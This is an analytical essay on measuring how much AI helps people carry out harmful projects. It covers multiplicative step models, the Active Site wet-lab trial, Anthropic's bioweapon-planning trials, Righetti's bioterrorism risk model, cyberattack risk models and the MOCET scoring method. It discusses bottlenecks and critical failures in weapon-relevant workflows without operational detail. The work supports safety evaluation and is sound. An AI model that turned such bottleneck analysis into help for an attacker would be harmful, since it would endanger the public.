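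By this measure, the least reliable component in a chain always matters most. If a project's three steps have success chances of 10%, 30% and 80%, the whole project has a 2.4% chance. The first step is the bottleneck, and perfecting the second would add only 5.6 percentage points. If AI raises the first step's chance to 90%, the second becomes the bottleneck, and perfecting it would add about 50 points.

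Gans and Goldfarb similarly conclude that automating part of a job can raise a worker's income, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable.

This makes it harder to judge a single AI model. If one model removes the first of two equal barriers and a later model removes the second, a company that measures only absolute uplift will find ten times as much in the later model, 90 percentage points rather than 9. Yet each model removed an equal barrier, and the 90-point jump also required the first model. An assessment can also go out of date without any change to the model if something unrelated to AI, such as cheaper equipment, lowers another barrier.

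### Changing the plan or bringing in help

The calculations so far assume a fixed list of steps and a fixed group of people, but people who get stuck look for another way or for someone who can help.

Risk analysts have traditionally used event trees, branching diagrams with a probability for each step, to assess the risk of terrorism. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concluded that event trees alone are insufficient because terrorism involves intelligent adversaries who make decisions. In Newswise's *risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, researcher Parnell says that adversaries "dynamically adapt their plans", so treating their choices like natural hazards may underestimate the risk.

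*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which a group has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, so an analyst who treats these figures as fixed expects the group to choose B. But if the group can find out in advance whether B would work, it will choose B if so and A if not. Its chance of success then rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%, although neither plan has become easier.

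An AI system that helped with this kind of research would provide uplift that a trial with a fixed plan can't detect. With or without the AI system, participants assigned to plan A would succeed 30% of the time and those assigned to plan B 60% of the time.

The example depends on very good research. Brown and Cox also consider weaker research, which shows only whether B's chance is 40% or 80%, and whether A's is 25% or 35%. Information is valuable here only if it can change the decision, and the group would choose B whatever it learned, so its overall chance would stay at 60%.

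AI can also change which plan is best by helping some plans more than others. Suppose the usual plan has a 2% chance of success without AI and 3% with it, while an alternative has 0.5% without AI and 10% with it. People who can recognise the better plan will follow the usual one without AI and the alternative with it, so their chance rises from 2% to 10%, a relative uplift of 5. Researchers would measure an uplift of 1.5 if they tested the usual plan alone and 20 if they tested the alternative alone.

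In general, for people who always choose the best plan:

relative uplift = (best chance with AI) / (best chance without AI)

When people can change plans, the uplift from AI can't be lower than the uplift on the plan that was best without AI, because they can always stay with that plan. A trial that uses the best unassisted plan therefore gives a minimum estimate. But novices may not recognise the better plan, and an overconfident AI system could talk them into a worse one.

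A group can also respond to a bottleneck by bringing in another person. Whether this works depends on how easily the group can separate the difficult step from the rest. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs whose tasks an employer can divide between people or machines from jobs whose tasks have to stay together. AI can take over one task in the first kind of job, leaving a person with a narrower job, but in the second kind it can only help the person who does the whole job.

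Even when a group can divide the work, handing it over takes effort. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models a handoff as requiring the new worker to reconstruct what others have already done. AI can reduce that effort by preserving context, which may change how people divide the work even if AI does none of the tasks itself.

Unlike a legitimate firm, a secretive group also takes a risk with every person it tries to recruit. Suppose a recruit would raise one step's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. If approaching that person has more than a one-in-three chance of ending the project, the attempt lowers the project's overall chance of success.

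A trial where each participant works alone through a set list of tasks misses most of this adaptation. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift in groups also matters if the threat comes from a group or institution. Gans makes a similar criticism of research on jobs, arguing that a study that holds the boundaries between occupations fixed can measure automation's effect within the old jobs and still miss much of its effect on workers.

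A fixed workflow makes uplift look too small because it leaves out better plans and outside help. But it may also make uplift look too large if it gives participants a workable plan and all the equipment they need, since this removes barriers that AI might not help with in reality.

### What freed time can't buy

Focusing freed effort on the remaining steps helps only if extra time makes those steps more likely to succeed. Some steps depend on hands-on skill that takes years to develop, or on access that other people control, and a few spare weeks won't provide either.

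If extra time doesn't help with any of the five unassisted steps, the focus effect disappears and the relative uplift falls back from 15 to 7.6. Even one such step caps the absolute chance of success, but the relative uplift can still be large unless the other steps were already easy.

People who skip related tasks miss what they would have learned from them, as in Trammell's *Workflows and Automation*, and this loss can also cancel the focus effect. If the person in the ten-step example spent twice as long on each remaining step but was half as productive, they would do each step no better than before.

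Economists' models differ on how easily people move to new tasks. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, considers two extremes. In its default version, workers move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones. In the other, each worker can do only one task, so the remaining tasks hold back growth as much as possible. For one person, how easily effort moves probably depends on the step. Someone can easily move an hour from reading to planning, but an extra hour at the lab bench helps much less if they don't know how to do the work.

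People may not spend freed time on the bottleneck even when they could. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 5,512 Korean workers. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average. But the correlation between time saved and change in output was only 0.008, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure during the working day.

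*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) found something similar among office workers with access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They finished documents written with colleagues about 25% sooner, but did not complete more documents overall as the main editor. The estimates are imprecise, and the time saving across all documents could have been zero.

Neither study provides much evidence about a determined group, because an employee who finishes early often gains nothing by doing more, while people pursuing their own goal have a strong reason to use the time. The Korean figures also rely on workers' own estimates, and 36% of users said that their output had fallen, often because they weren't yet used to the tools. Still, the studies are a good reason not to assume that every hour saved goes to the hardest remaining step.

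Scarce skill and access are most reliable as barriers when every workable plan requires them. If only the usual plan requires them, a group with more time and better advice may find one that doesn't. An analyst who relies on such a barrier therefore has to consider alternative plans as well as how hard the step is.

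## What human trials show about steps and whole projects

A trial can test the product formula if it records how many people complete each step and how many complete them all. The trial that comes closest to recording both was run by Hong and colleagues with the research nonprofit Active Site. When they published it in February 2026, it was the largest public trial of how AI affects what novices can do in a real biology laboratory.

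### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model a viral reverse genetics workflow, a way of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used only low-risk materials.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to the control group, which had search engines, textbooks and videos but no AI tools. The other 77 had the same resources plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone had taken a four-hour course on using AI.

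Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no instructions. The laboratory supplied all the equipment and materials, but participants had to pick the right ones from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which arm of the trial each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

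| | Without AI | With AI | Relative uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Second core task | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Third core task | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| All three | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, and participants with AI finished it about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture gap was significant (79.7% with AI against 62.5% without).

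Completing the three core tasks falls short of whole-project success as defined earlier, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks into one continuous workflow.

AI looks more helpful in the step-by-step results. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm completed the step. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives 16 out of 17.) This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps within a task aren't separate tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so an early lead can show up again at every later step. A model of how far each person got avoids this problem, and it gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI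 helped people progress.

The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This estimate is above one even though fewer people finished the sequence with AI, because the model also uses the results of the separate tasks, where people with AI did better.

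### Why 1.42 cubed did not appear

If AI makes each of three tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, and the gains multiply, success at the whole sequence should be 2.9 times as likely. About 14 people in the AI arm would then have completed it, rather than the four who did. A ratio of 2.9 is just outside both the trial's interval and the model's.

The actual ratios for these three tasks were 1.25, 0.85 and 1.54, which multiply to 1.6. The 2.9 figure was the wrong prediction for them because it is based on 1.42, which is an estimate for a new task of the same general kind.

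Even the 1.6 includes the gain from cell culture twice. Participants could attempt the third core task only after succeeding at cell culture, so AI's help with cell culture let more people attempt the third task, and the 1.54 already includes that effect. Without the 1.25, the product is 1.3, almost the same as the model's estimate for the sequence. At that ratio, one would expect six or seven people in the AI arm to finish, and chance could easily explain why only four did.

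So the trial doesn't contradict the product formula, because the gains on each step were small and AI may have hurt performance on one of them. The remaining questions are why AI helped so little and how small an effect the trial could have detected.

**Differences in skill.** In the control arm, 6.6% of participants completed all three tasks, but multiplying the three completion rates gives only 1.2%. The rule about cell culture explains part of the gap. Without cell culture, the product of the other two rates is 2.2%, still only a third of 6.6%. The same people tended to succeed at both tasks, as in the earlier example of strong and weak groups. Statistical models that allowed for individual skill also predicted the results much better than those that didn't.

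Skill differences may also have limited the uplift. In the control arm, five of the nine people who completed the third core task had also completed the second, compared with only four of 14 in the AI arm. This could mean that AI mostly helped people who could manage one hard task but not two. But the numbers are far too small to establish this, and the researchers found no sign that AI's effect on cell culture depended on a participant's experience or reasoning ability.

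Unlimited retries reduce relative uplift. This fits the cell culture results, where successful participants typically needed four attempts without AI and three with it. More than half of the control arm eventually succeeded, so even perfect help could have multiplied the success rate by at most 1.8. Retries are a poor explanation for the results on the other two core tasks. More than 80% of people in both arms failed each of those tasks despite being free to try again, so AI had plenty of room to raise the success rate.

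A very hard step that AI doesn't help with leaves the ratio of success rates with and without AI unchanged. It therefore can't explain the absence of a gain, but it can hide a gain, because when most people fail the step, few successes remain to compare and luck has a large effect on the result.

Participants easily got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but the models often gave wrong details on another core task. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm, but they were no better at requesting the right ones.

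The participants seem to have noticed these limits. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to find AI less helpful, while people in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some people may also have used AI badly, since 40% of the AI arm never uploaded a photograph to a model. But people who used AI more heavily, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture.

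The trial had low statistical power because far fewer people completed the core sequence than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete it. Outside experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

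Low statistical power and small gains on the separate tasks seem to deserve more weight than the other explanations. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as likely to finish, but weak evidence that they did not make them twice as likely.

One of the trial's senior researchers wrote in a METR post (2026) that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. The researcher also warned that such trials may understate what AI can do in the real world, because people take time to learn to use it well and developers take months to build tools around a new model. The models in the trial are now several generations old.

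### Smaller laboratory trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

| | Without AI | With AI | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
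| Completed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.33 |
| Test confirmed the intended product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

(One sentence in the paper mentions only one control participant who succeeded on the second attempt, but its table lists two.)

The relative uplift fell from 3 to 1.33 once people had a second attempt, as the retry model predicts. But an expert also gave brief guidance to people who were stuck, so the second attempt wasn't a pure retry. In each group, one person passed every daily check without making the intended product.

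Each group had five people, so these results are only suggestive. If AI had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four.

An even smaller pilot, which Anthropic ran in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic laboratory tasks, found no uplift, according to the company's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI, which left little room for improvement. Anthropic took this as a sign that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many people think. The high success rate for cell culture in the Active Site trial fits that view, but the low rates on the other core tasks don't.

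### Why the gains are larger on a computer

Novices gain much more from AI when they only have to produce an answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight sets of biology problems. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. AI raised average accuracy roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to over 17%.

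The paper's headline figure is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The paper describes this as how many times more accurate people were with AI, but the odds ratio is somewhat larger than the ratio of the two success rates. For comparison, the odds ratio for cell culture in the Active Site trial was about 1.8.

One reason for the gap is that an AI system can do a computer task by itself, while in a laboratory someone still has to turn a good answer into a physical result. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On one set of problems, the best model scored 0.605, while novices with AI averaged 0.422. A novice who copied the model's answers would have done better.

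The starting points also differ. When only 5% of unassisted answers are correct, accuracy can in principle rise twentyfold, but when 55% of people complete a task without help, the success rate cannot even double. Laboratory work also gives people feedback, which test questions usually don't. Participants in the Active Site trial could see that an attempt had failed and try again, which helped those without AI too.

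AI improved scores on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology task, on which novices with AI scored 0.534 and those without it scored 0.582. The researchers suspect AI didn't help there because they had given everyone the most important published paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, a good part of AI's advantage on the other sets may have come from finding information. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so this result is hard to interpret. Task length doesn't seem to explain it, since the largest gain came on a long coding task.

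Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare them. This shows that AI can greatly raise novices' scores on knowledge questions. It doesn't show that novices with AI can match experts at a whole project, because none of the eight sets measured that.

### Written plans and critical failures

AI companies often test planning because it is faster and safer to study than laboratory work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reports as a 2.53-fold uplift. The uplift from Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was 1.70-fold.

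Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. It judged 2.53 too close to the lower threshold to rule out a dangerous capability, and released the model with stronger safeguards. The uplift could not have reached 5, because the control group scored 25% and no plan can score more than 100%, which limits the ratio to 4.

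Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, errors that would each be enough to make the project fail. Counting these errors is a better way to judge whether a plan would work than giving it a score.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures.

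| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than those with Mythos Preview. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview had two critical failures.

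The fall from 6.6 to 4.3 is about a third, which sounds modest. But a protocol works only if it has no critical failures, and the chance of that may have risen much more. Suppose the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent, fairly rare events. If the average is m, then:

chance of no critical failures = exp(−m)

This gives 0.14% for an average of 6.6 and 1.4% for an average of 4.3, a tenfold rise. The variable m has the same role as total difficulty in the failure argument.

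Anthropic would consider the result notable if the average fell below 1.8 failures. By the same formula, an average of 1.8 corresponds to a 17% chance of a protocol with no failures. If the average started at 4.3, that chance could rise another twelvefold before the average crossed the threshold.

However, there are reasons not to rely on the tenfold figure. It compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure uplift over existing tools. Measured against the older Opus 4.5, the rise is only 3.7-fold, although participants using that model had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours. The groups were also small, so even if the Poisson model were exactly right, a 95% interval for the tenfold rise would run from about 1.4 to 72.

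The Poisson model may well be wrong. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, the same averages would imply a 27-fold rise, from 0.03% to 0.7%. If nobody could avoid one of the failures, the chance would be zero with both models. We can't tell from the averages which of these cases is true.

All five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone had between three and five critical failures. If the number of failures followed a Poisson distribution with an average of four, all five protocols would fall in that range only about one time in 20. The model may have kept making the same few mistakes. If so, the chance of a protocol with no critical failures could be far below 1.4%, and would stay there until a new model fixed those mistakes.

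Writing a protocol also differs from carrying out a project. People in a laboratory may find and correct a mistake, so a critical failure in the written protocol need not end the project. But even a perfect protocol can fail in practice, and Anthropic stresses that the procedure remains difficult even for experts.

### Novices or experts

Most of these trials recruited novices, which some critics think is the wrong group to study. If skilled groups account for most unassisted successes, even a small relative uplift for them could add a lot of risk. The worst outcomes may also require new research, which novices can't do.

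Anthropic has one threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds and another for expert-backed teams that could make new weapons, with damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. METR points out that the Active Site trial directly tested only whether AI help let novices do laboratory work that they couldn't do otherwise. Trials with expert teams would be harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

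The counterargument is that novices are far more numerous than experts and may gain more from AI. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, several experts independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that it may only seem that way because people can't see the errors outside their own field. Anthropic's 2025 essay adds that AI, unlike a website, can guide someone through an unfamiliar process as difficulties arise.

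The formula for combining groups shows what the disagreement depends on. If a group accounts for a share w of the expected harm without AI, and AI multiplies that group's harm by R, then:

added harm from the group = w × (R − 1)

Suppose that without AI, experts account for 90% of the expected harm and novices for 10%, and that AI multiplies the experts' harm by 1.3 and the novices' by 5. Experts then add 27% of the original total and novices add 40%, so novices account for more of the increase. If novices began with only 2%, they would add 8% and experts 29%. Nobody has measured these shares, and the Active Site trial gives only a rough estimate of R for novices using 2025 models.

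Forecasters seem to think that both novices and experts matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That would be consistent with novices accounting for a quarter of the original risk and AI helping no one else. But a fivefold uplift for novices would probably also lead forecasters to expect AI to help experts more than they had thought, so the quarter isn't a reliable estimate of the novices' share.

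Choosing between novices and experts also leaves out the many people in between, such as biologists who work in a different field. In another trial described in the Mythos Preview system card, ten biologists with doctorates used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed, whereas specialists could consistently produce largely feasible plans.

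By September 2026, the gap looked narrower in at least one setting. In the defensive tabletop exercise on crop protection mentioned earlier, graders could not reliably tell generalist teams from specialists. The exercise had only five biologists, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The result also doesn't prove that AI closed the gap, since the teams might have produced similar plans without it. If AI did close it, many more people could now plan at a specialist's level, and a trial that recruited only novices would not detect the change.

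## From step results to total risk: published models

A trial can show how much AI helps people complete a step, but a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know how much more harm to expect. That also depends on how many people would attempt the project and how much damage a success would do. Published models mostly combine these by multiplying:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

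When several groups might attempt the project, one does this for each group and adds the results.

Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, laid out a six-step chain of this kind for biological threats, with a probability for each step. Nobody had the data to estimate the probabilities, so Walsh rated each step's chance of success as low, medium or high, and suggested worrying most about AI that raises a step's rating from low or medium. Walsh also warned that the chance of success and the harm aren't independent, because a more damaging plan may be harder to carry out and may provoke a stronger public health response. Later models replace the ratings with numbers, but most of those numbers are still expert judgements.

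### Righetti's model of biological risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the annual chance that one person or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. The model multiplies six parameters:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could do the technical work under good conditions
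- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory
- the share of those who would try in a given year
- the chance that a completed attempt grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti then asks what would change if AI passed two hypothetical tests. In one, a three-month trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete the technical work by 10 percentage points. In the other, a panel of judges rates the plans that graduates write with AI as satisfactory. (The eight-week trial of mid-2025 models found no such rise in technical success, though its wide interval just about allows one.)

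The table gives the central estimates for the first four parameters. An arrow marks a value that changes with AI.

| | PhD biologists | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the technical work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Of those, would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

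For every group, the chance of an epidemic after a completed attempt is 20%, and the expected number of deaths is 2.5 million. (The report labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the figures are success rates.)

The planning help doesn't change any number in the table. Righetti expects AI to make practical success more likely, but also expects the people newly able to do the technical work to be less capable than those who could already do it. In the model, these two effects roughly cancel out. Without the planning help, the third row would presumably have fallen.

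With AI, the number of people who could complete both parts rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of capable people grows 11-fold but the risk grows only 7-fold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are much less likely to try.

### Where the sevenfold increase comes from

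Multiplying the central estimates in the table gives nearly the same totals as Righetti's simulations, so one can change them one at a time to see how much each contributes:

| Change, added to the ones above it | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Technical success among science graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Technical success rises in the other two groups | 0.69% |
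| Willingness to try doubles among science graduates and others | 1.14% |

The 10-point rise that the trial would measure accounts for about a third of the increase. Another fifth comes from AI helping the other two groups, which the trial wouldn't test. Nearly half comes from more people being willing to try. Righetti assumes this would happen if they knew AI made success much more likely, but no uplift trial measures it.

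The shares depend on the order of the changes. Doubling willingness first, while few people were capable, would add only 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.45. Righetti finds the same interaction with larger changes. If only science graduates' technical success rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year, and if only their willingness rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

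AI also changes which groups account for the risk. Without AI, PhD biologists account for about three-quarters of it and science graduates for less than a fifth, although the graduates outnumber the biologists by more than a hundred to one. With AI, science graduates account for 60%. Their risk rises 22-fold because their technical success rises 11-fold and their willingness doubles, but the total rises only sevenfold because their initial share was small.

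### Intervals and reviewers

The 90% interval for the annual chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI, and from 0.15% to 13% with it. The top of the range without AI is above the central estimate with AI, so the level of risk is more uncertain than whether AI raises it. Some of the uncertainty, such as any error in the chance that a completed attempt causes an epidemic, cancels out in the ratio of the two risks.

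Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median annual chance was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, and their median expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Among the six experts alone, the median chance rose only threefold, from 0.2% to 0.6%, mainly because they expected AI to make far fewer additional people capable.

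The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it looks, because they read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before answering. Righetti acknowledges that this may have anchored them. The reviewers also disagreed widely with each other, and for some parameters their ranges didn't overlap.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. In the example for ransomware attacks on small companies, the baseline is 10 groups making 200 attempts each per year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success. This comes to roughly $102 million in damage a year.

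Gains can compound across these four factors just as they do across steps. If AI raised each factor by 50%, the expected damage would be about five times as high.

The modellers divide an attack into steps, using a public catalogue of attackers' objectives, and keep only the steps where failure would ruin the whole attack. Experts estimate the chance of success on each step given success on the previous one, which allows for differences in skill. The modellers multiply these estimates to get the attack's overall chance of success. If any of several methods would complete a step, the model can combine them so that only one has to work.

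The experts make each estimate for a hypothetical AI system that can solve security test problems up to a given difficulty. To save effort, the modellers didn't ask how AI would change steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Improving one such step can only raise the overall chance of success a little, but gains across several steps multiply. The ransomware model has three steps with success rates of about 90%, and perfect help with all three would make the attack up to 1.37 times as likely to succeed.

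Nine human experts made estimates for the ransomware model. For the other eight risk models, the modellers prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make estimates as five different security experts. One human expert then checked these estimates for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, total risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. Total risk was lower with AI in the other two scenarios. With an AI system that could solve all the test problems, total risk was significantly higher still. Today's models are stronger than those of late 2025, so the estimates for the late-2025 models are probably out of date.

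The size of the uplift depended heavily on who made the estimates. In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. If the simulated experts' estimates were also too low in the other eight models, those models understate the uplift.

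### Narrow bottlenecks and friction

The simulated experts often explained their estimates by citing narrow bottlenecks. In the scenario of attacks on large infrastructure, they consistently judged that the AI of late 2025 couldn't meaningfully help with one demanding kind of work, but that a system able to solve all the test problems probably could. They expected much larger gains once AI passed such a bottleneck.

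This fits the failure argument, but the evidence is a language model's account of its own estimates. It is a reason to look for such bottlenecks, but it doesn't prove they exist.

The two scenarios in which AI lowered the total risk were espionage by top state groups and ransomware attacks on large companies. The rationale from the simulated experts was that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers and might mislead them. A mediocre assistant could plausibly slow down an expert, and small losses on several factors multiply into a larger one.

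However, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives a second cause for the fall in total risk, unrelated to friction. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even when the typical value stays the same. Suppose the baseline has a 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of $10 million, for an average of $1.9 million. An estimator who leaves out the rare large loss cuts the average nearly in half without believing that AI makes attackers less effective. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI hindered these groups.

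### MOCET

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, propose an automated method that doesn't require asking experts. A language model writes instructions for a harmful project, and the method treats each step as an independent trial that succeeds or fails. To estimate a step's chance of success, it finds the 20 most similar items in a set of test questions and uses the success rate on those. It then multiplies the chances for all the steps together, and multiplies the result by the average number of casualties in past attacks of the same type.

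Kim and Potluri applied this method to a small open model with weakened safeguards and had two annotators with doctoral-level training rate the same instructions. For one type of attack, the method estimated a 1.2% chance of success and the annotators estimated 16.5%. For another, the estimates were 0.8% and 0.5%. Two comparisons can't show whether the method is biased, and the annotators may have been wrong too.

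The method makes the strong assumption that the user can't check facts, ask follow-up questions, or generate several sets of instructions and pick the best. It therefore leaves out repairing failed steps, which could raise the chance of finishing the ten-step project without AI from 0.6% to 35% if the person noticed five out of six failures. But the method could also overestimate success, because it assumes that correct information is enough and leaves out the skill needed to use it.

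Multiplying the success rates of the steps also ignores shared causes of failure. A language model that is weak in one part of a subject may get several related steps wrong together, and the product then understates how often a whole set of instructions is correct.

Kim and Potluri describe their scores as order-of-magnitude estimates but also call the method robust, because a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the score by about 1%. That calculation assumes the average step probability is correct, so the errors in individual steps nearly cancel. Even then, the error grows with the number of steps and is about 5% for ten. If all ten probabilities are 10% too high, the score is 2.6 times the correct value.

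They also argue that the method is reliable for comparing safeguards, since the score always falls when a step's chance of success falls. The formula does have this property, but the score could still rank two AI systems wrongly if users notice one system's mistakes more easily than the other's. A score for one AI system also doesn't measure uplift, because the method has no baseline without AI.

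### What the results are most sensitive to

The three approaches differ in what they assume about steps and people:

| | Righetti | *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Kim and Potluri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Practical success depends on technical success, by judgement | Each step depends on the one before, but the four main factors are independent | All steps are independent |
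| Retries | Part of the estimate of technical success | Part of the step estimates and the attempts per year | None |
| Adaptation | More people try when AI helps, but defences stay the same | Some choice of method within a step, but defences stay the same | None |
| Actors | Individuals and very small groups, at three levels of education | One type of attacker per scenario, from amateurs to leading states | An untrained person who follows instructions literally |

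**Independence.** Righetti estimates that about 20% of novices would overcome the practical obstacles, but raises this figure for those who have already managed the technical work, since they are probably more capable or more determined. The report gives the adjusted figure as 26%, 33% and 50% in different places. Using the central estimates, risk increases sevenfold at 26% and nearly tenfold at 50%. The higher figure gives more weight to the groups that AI helps most.

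In the cyber models, correlation between the main factors, such as the number of attempts and the damage per success, could matter as much as correlation between steps. Suppose attackers average 200 attempts a year, with a constant success rate and average damage of $0.8 million per success. If they make 300 attempts in years when each success does $1.2 million in damage, and 100 in years when each does $0.4 million, average annual damage is 25% higher than the product of the averages.

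Righetti estimates that of the people who put at least a month into such a project, 32% would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. The median forecasts in a survey Righetti draws on implied that 63% of successes by science graduates would come from those who persisted for at least a year. To raise the overall success rate by much, AI would therefore have to help people who currently give up early.

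Yet the AI scenario applies the full 10-point gain from a three-month trial to everyone who tries. If only the 32% who last three months gained 10 points, technical success among science graduates would rise by about 3 points, and the annual chance of an epidemic would be 0.7% instead of 1.1%. This lower estimate could be too low, because people who continue longer may gain more, and good advice may persuade people not to give up.

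**Adaptation.** Righetti's estimates of the risk with AI describe it before anyone adds safeguards, which suits a company deciding whether it needs them. The cyber models also leave out new defences, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. A critic discussing *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post introducing the cyber models, objected that attackers will make many more attempts if attacks become very profitable, while defenders will spend more if they lose a lot of money. Either response could change the total risk greatly, but in opposite directions.

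The modellers agreed that being static was probably the models' biggest drawback. They could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate how strong the links are, and poor estimates might make the results worse.

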